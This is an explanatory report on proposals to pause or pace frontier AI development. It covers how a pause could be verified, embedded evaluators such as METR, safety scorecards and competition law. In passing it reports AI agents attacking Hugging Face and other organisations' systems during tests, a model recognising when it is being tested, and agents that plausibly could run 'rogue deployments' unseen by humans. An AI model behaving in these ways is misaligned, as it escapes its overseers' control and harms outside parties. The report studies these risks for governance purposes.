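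*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which failed safety tests trigger a pause. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already released, and holds back related research papers. The developer or an auditor then alerts the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be higher than the one it failed.

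A developer that had to stop alone after finding a danger would have a good reason not to look for one. A joint pause weakens that reason because competitors must stop too. But Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer lagging behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. It could keep working if its own models were too weak to count as similar to the one that prompted the pause. Alaga and Schuett leave both the definition of "similar" and the danger threshold to later research.

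They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Money or prestige may outweigh the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
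| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
| Legal duty | A law with fines | A regulator | The regulator | Lawmakers have to pass it |

Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor version comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and they prefer any of the other versions to the voluntary one. The pauses in the summer of 2026 resembled the voluntary version. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their own models broke into other organisations' systems, and each decided for itself when to resume.

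The tests that would trigger a pause have become less dependable since 2023. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that researchers testing OpenAI's Astra model found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Because Astra had neither passed nor clearly failed, an agreement requiring a pause after a failed test would have allowed the release, while one requiring a pass before release would have stopped it. The second rule would be much harder for developers to accept, since better tests could take months to develop.

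### From a verified pause to Amodei's three steps

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems able to build their own successors might make it easier for humans to lose control. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the essay closed by calling for a slowdown and raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that the participants could verify. If developers can check whether their rivals have stopped, none of them has to stop on trust and risk being the only one. But someone must first build the means of checking, and rivals must let inspectors in before any of them has stopped.

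If all developers pause at once, each keeps its position, which suits a front-runner such as Anthropic better than a company in fourth place. That company might still agree if it feared an accident enough, or if the pause let it close part of the gap.

By September, Amodei was arguing for pacing instead. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone.
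2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step has four levels. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. The last level is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

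Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that outsiders cannot measure a company's rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. This precedent suggests that developers and governments should start with limits they can verify, even if those are not the ones they most want.

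Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) usefully distinguishes Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators from the other two steps. Admitting evaluators requires Anthropic to spend money and give up some secrecy and freedom of action, so the promise is credible. The other two steps are demands that would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic gives up little by making them.

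#### The answers

On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. He then promised to match the offer on evaluators. In a longer statement, partly reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that pacing means accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible. His example was that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that an activity is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

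Altman also wrote that developers need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition law. He and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, because a company can write a safety case by itself, while Amodei was asking for help with limits that competitors would set together.

Musk replied, "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan in the first two days.

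#### A framework without terms

On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Its five signatories were state lawmakers who sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California. They wanted the developers to negotiate the framework jointly and third parties to be able to verify it, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

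The lawmakers set no limit, trigger or deadline in their statement. They asked developers to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race, but safety and capability have no common unit of measurement. The lawmakers may have been right to leave the details to people with technical knowledge, but as a result no developer had to accept or reject any specific terms.

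#### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to a measurable rule on 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

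OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N].

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this single, easily measured number despite the commercial sensitivity. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress.

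Competitors would first have to agree on the test text and on how to count words, because models divide text differently. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning, tools and more time to reason can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would push developers towards those methods. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations, which would help, but developers could dispute each additional test too. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

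### What is agreed and what is only endorsed

The companies have made firm promises about inspection and internal controls, but not about speed. Anthropic and OpenAI have made matching promises to admit evaluators, but they have no contract with each other, so either could withdraw. Six companies signed a joint text, the White House Accord, but it covers only controls, audits and board oversight. The leaders of several companies have endorsed pacing in general, but the limits in Amodei's second step, the lawmakers' framework and OpenAI's thresholds are still proposals.

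OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have a private understanding, since they were already working together on safety in September. However, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards. That would be an odd complaint if the three had a working agreement with checks.

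### What to limit

A slowdown agreement could restrict training, internal use of new models, release, or the computing power used for capability research. Each of these limits leaves developers other ways to get ahead.

| Activity limited | What outsiders can see | How a developer could evade the limit | Where effort could shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training large models | Very little | Split one large run into several, or call it an experiment | Further training of existing models |
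| Internal use of a new model | Almost nothing | Use the model before its training officially ends | Research with the previous model |
| Release | A missing product | Offer a "preview" to selected customers | Internal research |
| Computing power for capability research | Some data centres, but not their use | Label capability work as safety work | Cheaper experiments and better methods |

A training limit restricts an expensive activity that needs thousands of chips, so inspectors inside a company have something definite to look for. But developers can prepare data, buy chips and refine their methods during a pause, then train a larger model when it ends. Alaga and Schuett note that companies should plan in advance how to use computing power that a pause leaves idle. Companies that use it to test ideas for the next run may recover much of the lost time.

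Limits on internal use target recursive self-improvement more directly. A joint version of Anthropic's 14-day rule would have to define when training ends. Otherwise a less scrupulous signatory could keep a nearly finished model in training for another month while using it for research. The rule would also need a test for what advances the frontier. In *ModelTalk*, Lambert, Sun and Schneider discuss Lambert's view that nobody can measure the frontier.

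Release is the easiest activity to check, but limiting it helps least if the main fear is loss of control. A ban on releases would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during internal tests. A ban could also make the race harder to see, because developers would continue to improve models that outsiders could not examine. It would do more against criminal misuse, since criminals mostly need a product they can access.

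A limit on research computing power comes closest to limiting the quantity that sets the pace in Gan's model. But if the limit is a share of each developer's total computing power, it may not slow research when that total grows. Suppose a developer uses half its computing power for capability research and agrees to cut this to a quarter. If its total doubles over the next year, it will end the year using as much computing power for capability research as before. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but the signatories would have to revise it as they found ways to learn more from each chip.

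AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way to enforce a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Companies would have to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running existing models. The project wants the government to impose the pause, but developers could put the same rule in a contract. They would keep earning money from customers, and inspectors would not need to separate safety research from capability research, because both would have to stop. The rule's main drawback is that it stops safety research, which the pause is supposed to make time for. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the inference was for outside customers, because reinforcement learning also involves running a model many times to produce answers it then learns from.

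### The other terms

If three developers agree not to use any new frontier model for capability research during its first 60 days, they have settled the activity, the trigger and the duration. They still have to decide who can join, who checks compliance, how a member leaves, and what must be true before research resumes.

A fixed period is simple to check, but it might end before anyone understands the model. The developers could instead wait until the model meets a safety standard, but they would need a judge whom all three accept. They could also combine the two by waiting at least 60 days and letting an auditor extend the period. If the auditor could extend it without limit, the auditor would have the power that Alaga and Schuett think developers might refuse to give.

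The checks must detect cheating before it produces a lasting advantage. If an evaluator reviews records of computing use only every three months, a developer could break the 60-day rule for an entire waiting period before anyone noticed. With weekly reviews, it would gain at most a few days, unless it hid the records.

Exit terms involve a similar trade-off. If members can leave at once, one of them could prepare in secret and gain a head start on the day it leaves. Requiring thirty days' notice gives the others time to restart too, but it also delays a member that wants to respond to a sudden advance by an outsider. Amodei thinks American developers usually lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, so most members could probably wait thirty days without falling behind. A shorter notice period might apply if an independent body confirmed that the outsider had caught up.

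### Developers outside the agreement

Other American companies are the most immediate problem because they are so close behind. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Google did not, Google might pass them within a few months. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. Google released several frontier models that autumn, although Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as concluding in September that regulation was the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

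Open-weight developers, whose downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months according to an Epoch AI estimate, cannot recall copies of a model after someone finds a danger, even if they join the agreement later. A signatory that sells access through its own servers can still restrict its model. Alaga and Schuett therefore say that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models, which amounts to asking some companies to abandon their business model.

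For Chinese developers, Amodei's upper estimate of six to twelve months fits the roughly eight months that GLM-5.3 took to nearly match Mythos at hacking. Both figures fit less well with Epoch's four months, since several of the strongest open models are Chinese. Part of the difference may be that one comparison uses released models and the other uses internal ones. mtslive's *America First* goes further than Amodei, claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model.

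#### How much delay a lead can buy

Let L be the leader's lead, defined as the number of months the follower would need, at its present pace, to reach the leader's current position. If the leader slows to a fraction f of its old pace and the follower does not slow down, the follower catches up after L/(1 − f) months.

| Lead | Leader stops completely | Leader goes at half pace | Leader goes at three-quarters pace |
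|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

A gentler slowdown preserves the lead for longer, but the total delay by the time the follower catches up always equals the initial lead, L. For example, a leader that is six months ahead and goes at half pace for a year makes six months' worth of progress, so it is six months behind its old schedule when the follower draws level. It would also have lost six months if it had stopped completely.

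Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By his estimate of the American lead, American developers could gain six months to a year before Chinese developers caught up. The rest would have to come from a longer lead, from Chinese restraint, or from Chinese developers slowing down for some other reason. For example, if part of their speed comes from training on American models' answers, as Anthropic alleges, they will improve more slowly when there are fewer new American models to copy.

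This helps to explain why Amodei wants to slow down and tighten controls on chip exports to China at the same time. The New Indian Express sees a tension between these aims and cites a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei's plan assumes the last of these. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

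If that is right, telling Beijing about incidents like the Hugging Face attack could do more for an eventual agreement than restricting chips. According to the article, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data. Export controls could still extend the lead, and so allow a longer delay without an agreement. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China while still insisting on the controls.

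### Whether to slow down at all

#### The White House and Beijing

Within three days of Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If winning is worth that much, almost no reduction in risk could justify losing ground, and in the race model the room for agreement is smallest when the winner's advantage is greatest. But the argument assumes that the winner will keep control of what it has built, which is the point in dispute.

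The Chinese reaction was hostile too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The state-run newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to "curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is evidence against Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls, which would keep Chinese companies behind even if they cooperated. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer that treated both sides alike.

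Neither refusal prevents American companies from making agreements that need no government help, but the refusals do make the more ambitious parts of Amodei's second step much less likely, since he thinks some limits on speed need official support. Il Foglio questions whether a global agreement on pace is needed to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test environment, and recommends certified containment, fast incident reports and full liability for negligent releases. These measures would probably have reduced the damage in July, but they would help less if the next models were better than their developers at finding gaps in the containment.

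#### Spending the lead

Amodei argues that slowing "from ‘extremely fast’ to ‘only somewhat fast’ gives up relatively little strategic advantage". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and that fear of China is therefore a weak objection even to a pause. On this view, the United States could slow down or pause without Chinese agreement and speed up again if China closed the gap.

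That plan depends on noticing in time that the gap is closing. Chinese developers may keep their best models private, as American ones do, and a company that has moved its engineers to other work cannot return to full speed immediately. A more cautious plan would leave a margin for error by limiting the total delay to, for example, three months if the estimated lead is six to twelve. Three months is twice the delay Anthropic announced for its next training run, but far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

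#### Stopping

Others think pacing falls well short of what the danger requires. thezvi complains that Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" without explaining why he is confident that developers can build advanced AI safely, or how Anthropic would know if they couldn't. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei opposes a pause only because China would continue, better verification could change his mind, but if he would oppose one even with China on board, then he disagrees with people who want to stop about the danger itself, which no treaty design would resolve.

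The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes a pause on different grounds, arguing that the global institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. This objection is strongest against an indefinite worldwide ban, which would require monitoring computing everywhere for decades. It applies much less to a pause in which a few companies let auditors inspect their data centres for several months.

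In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan are more cautious about timing. They believe slowing AI could delay new medicines and other large benefits, and they are unsure how soon AI research will be fully automated. They want the United States to prepare now through measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. With enough preparation, they think it might be possible to manage the risks while AI advances and spreads faster than it does today. Developers could do some of this preparation themselves by agreeing on definitions and testing inspections before any of them has to stop.

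## Outside evaluators and public scorecards

A rule that keeps new models out of capability research for their first 60 days will hold only while each developer believes the others are following it. A rival's assurance is weak evidence, because a developer that was cheating would say the same thing. An outsider has to check compliance soon enough to catch a cheating developer before it builds a lasting lead. What the outsider needs to examine depends on what the developers promised.

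| Promise | What a checker must observe | How far an outsider gets | What stays hard from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ran a safety test | The full test records and the version of the model tested | A published summary, which may omit bad results | Whether the model recognised the test |
| A safeguard works | The results of determined attacks on it | Quite far, because anyone can attack a released product | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
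| A training run has not begun | Activity on every large group of chips the company owns or rents | Almost nowhere | Chips the company has not mentioned |
| A new model is not used for capability research | Which jobs used the model, and why | Nowhere | Experiments that serve both safety and capability |

An evaluator can confirm that a test took place from one set of records, but to confirm that a training run has not begun, the evaluator must know about every place where it could be happening. The evaluator can compare the computing time in a company's job records with the time its chips could have supplied, since a large gap would suggest missing records.

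If the records look complete, checking a small sample each week can be enough to find violations. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 jobs a week on a new model, and ten of them break the 60-day rule. An evaluator who reads 50 records chosen at random has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. After four weeks, the chance is 87 percent. But the evaluator needs access to the records and must be able to recognise capability research when a job is labelled as something harmless.

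### A desk inside the company

Outside evaluators used to have far fewer rights. The non-profit METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that this work should not be considered an audit. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal agreement that those findings would affect a release.

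By the spring of 2026, METR was studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

That was a single project. In September, Amodei promised ongoing access for a team that would verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Ongoing access matters for a rule like the 60-day one, because a company could follow it during a visit and break it the week after.

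On 18 September, Anthropic announced Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

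Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so.

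Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what it removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. That requirement doesn't meet the standard Amodei set in September, when he promised publication "without editorial control". Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review. It also plans an intermediate level at which evaluators will see more and publish without approval.

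As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter from evaluators asking for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic softened its position within days, but the letter was only one of several pressures on it.

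OpenAI, which promised to match Anthropic's commitment, has agreements with four outside assessors, each for a particular task. Evaluators with a fixed task are less likely to notice a problem that nobody asked them to study. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Evaluators who are already at the company when something goes wrong should find such gaps sooner.

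### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On 5 November, METR published its findings most relevant to pacing. They came from a separate project that began before the embedded team's work, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

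METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

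METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI's contribution the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

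Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A researcher who does half of a project 12 times faster and the other half at the old speed finishes it only 1.8 times as fast.

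#### How far to trust the estimate

The result depends heavily on analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave METR figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers in the index, the figure for Anthropic fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

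Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

He may be right, but a pacing agreement would have to reassure those other developers. They would have to trust METR's judgement instead of its evidence. They might find this easier if METR had the same access at every company and could compare them. One measure that companies were discussing in October would make such comparisons harder by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR's embedded team at Anthropic already keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate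 with the company on other projects.

The estimate also shows how hard a speed limit would be to enforce. Suppose each developer had agreed not to improve its models at more than 1.5 times its old pace. METR's main estimate would put Anthropic over the limit, but the confidence interval reaches down to 1.5, and the company could point to an analysis that gives 1.1. METR also had to compare about a year of results with the period before, so a developer that sped up could be far ahead before anyone proved it. A rule about an activity, such as the 60-day wait, would be easier for developers to police.

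Outsiders can still use METR's findings to test a company's own commitments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. Outsiders would have had little basis for asking for that analysis without METR's report.

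### Are the evaluators independent enough?

thezvi praises the promise of embedded evaluators but thinks it "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. The ban on seeing model architecture is a real gap. If a developer switched to a design that reasons mostly in numbers, an evaluator would probably notice that the model wrote less reasoning, but might not be able to work out why.

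#### Money and access

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, which gives Accenture a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep Anthropic as a client. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under pooled funding, all developers would pay into one fund and someone else would assign the evaluators.

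METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It has other funding, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, when drafting and editing their report on the Hugging Face attack, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Every evaluator who relies on an invitation faces this pressure, regardless of who funds them. A law that guaranteed access would largely remove it.

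#### Personal ties

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants.

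METR's publications are the best evidence in its defence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the argument's rigour and the staff survey behind it. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published that. However, the review does not show what METR would do if its findings threatened a major release. A ban on social ties might also leave almost nobody qualified, because METR is among the few organisations able to do this work.

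#### Six people without a veto

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He is right about a full audit, since six people could spend all their time reading internal reports, but they could manage a narrower task, such as sampling job records to check a 60-day rule.

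The comparison with banks also fails because outside evaluators have less power than bank supervisors. A bank can't expel its supervisors, and they can order it to change its conduct. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Even legal power may not be enough if supervisors are slow to use it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

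Evaluators' lack of a veto is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop a dangerous model. It matters less for an agreement between developers, because rivals can punish cheating by resuming the race. To do that, they need an evaluator who can find the breach and announce it quickly. Anthropic could respond by ending its arrangement with METR, but if METR were free to disclose this, rivals would have good reason to assume that Anthropic had cheated.

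#### Checking conduct and judging safety

In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR researcher Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it how to pass such tests.

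Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators then try to confirm or refute them in public. This would help make the claims less vague, but even a precise claim may be impossible to test with current methods. Developers that want an agreement soon could begin with rules about conduct, such as a 60-day wait, because evaluators can already check whether a company complied. If developers instead promised to wait until a model is safe, evaluators would have to determine whether it is, which is an unsolved scientific problem.

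### Grading the companies

Outside groups can publish scorecards without an invitation from the companies they grade. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition grades nine companies. Reviewers consider 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They give letter grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

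| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
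| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | D- |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points. Large differences are more informative. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the control of far more powerful AI, and six of the nine failed. The institute campaigns for a slower pace and has demanding standards, but this affects how high the grades are more than how the companies rank.

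A scorecard can strengthen a race to the top by giving recruits and customers an easy way to compare companies. There is little evidence that the Future of Life Institute's index has changed what companies do. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. California's law had also begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which may explain some of Meta's rise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic dropped its general pledge in February and still came first in July. The evidence of influence would be better if a company lost marks for a specific omission and corrected it before the next edition, with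 no law requiring it to.

#### Improving the grade instead of the safety

A company that wants a better grade will look for the easiest way to get one. If the six areas count equally, Meta could add a third of a point to its overall score either by moving from D+ to B+ on information sharing or by moving from F to C on existential safety. The first would mostly mean publishing more, whereas the second would require a credible plan for controlling AI that doesn't exist yet. Publishing more is useful in itself, but a reader who saw only the overall score could not tell which improvement Meta had made.

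Outside evaluators rely on documents that companies write, and companies can tailor those documents to get better scores. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy that it treats as its real one, and doubts that anyone could design a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. The study of the 2023 White House commitments had the same limitation, because it scored only what companies disclosed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index does not certify how safely any model performs in use.

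*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* offers Euro NCAP as a model. This programme has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily. Its testers crash the car and measure the damage, so a manufacturer improves its rating mainly by building a car that does better in crashes. Manufacturers can still design for the particular crashes in the test. AI developers could do the equivalent more easily by training a model on a test they know, so graders would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often. Graders would also need access to the models that companies use internally, which a scorecard based on public documents cannot cover.

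## Competition law and the cartel objection

An evaluator who confirms that three developers have stopped training also helps document an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to prevent such agreements. Petrol stations in a small town are also in a prisoner's dilemma, because all of them would earn more if they kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the others. The law is meant to keep them in that dilemma, because drivers benefit when the stations don't cooperate. Supporters of an AI slowdown, however, think the public would benefit if AI developers did cooperate.

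### Restricting output under US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking what effects they had or why the companies made them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

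Developers that agree to slow down would offer fewer new models, or offer them later, than if they competed, and a court might describe this as a restriction of output. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would see an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable, though only the first agreement limits speed.

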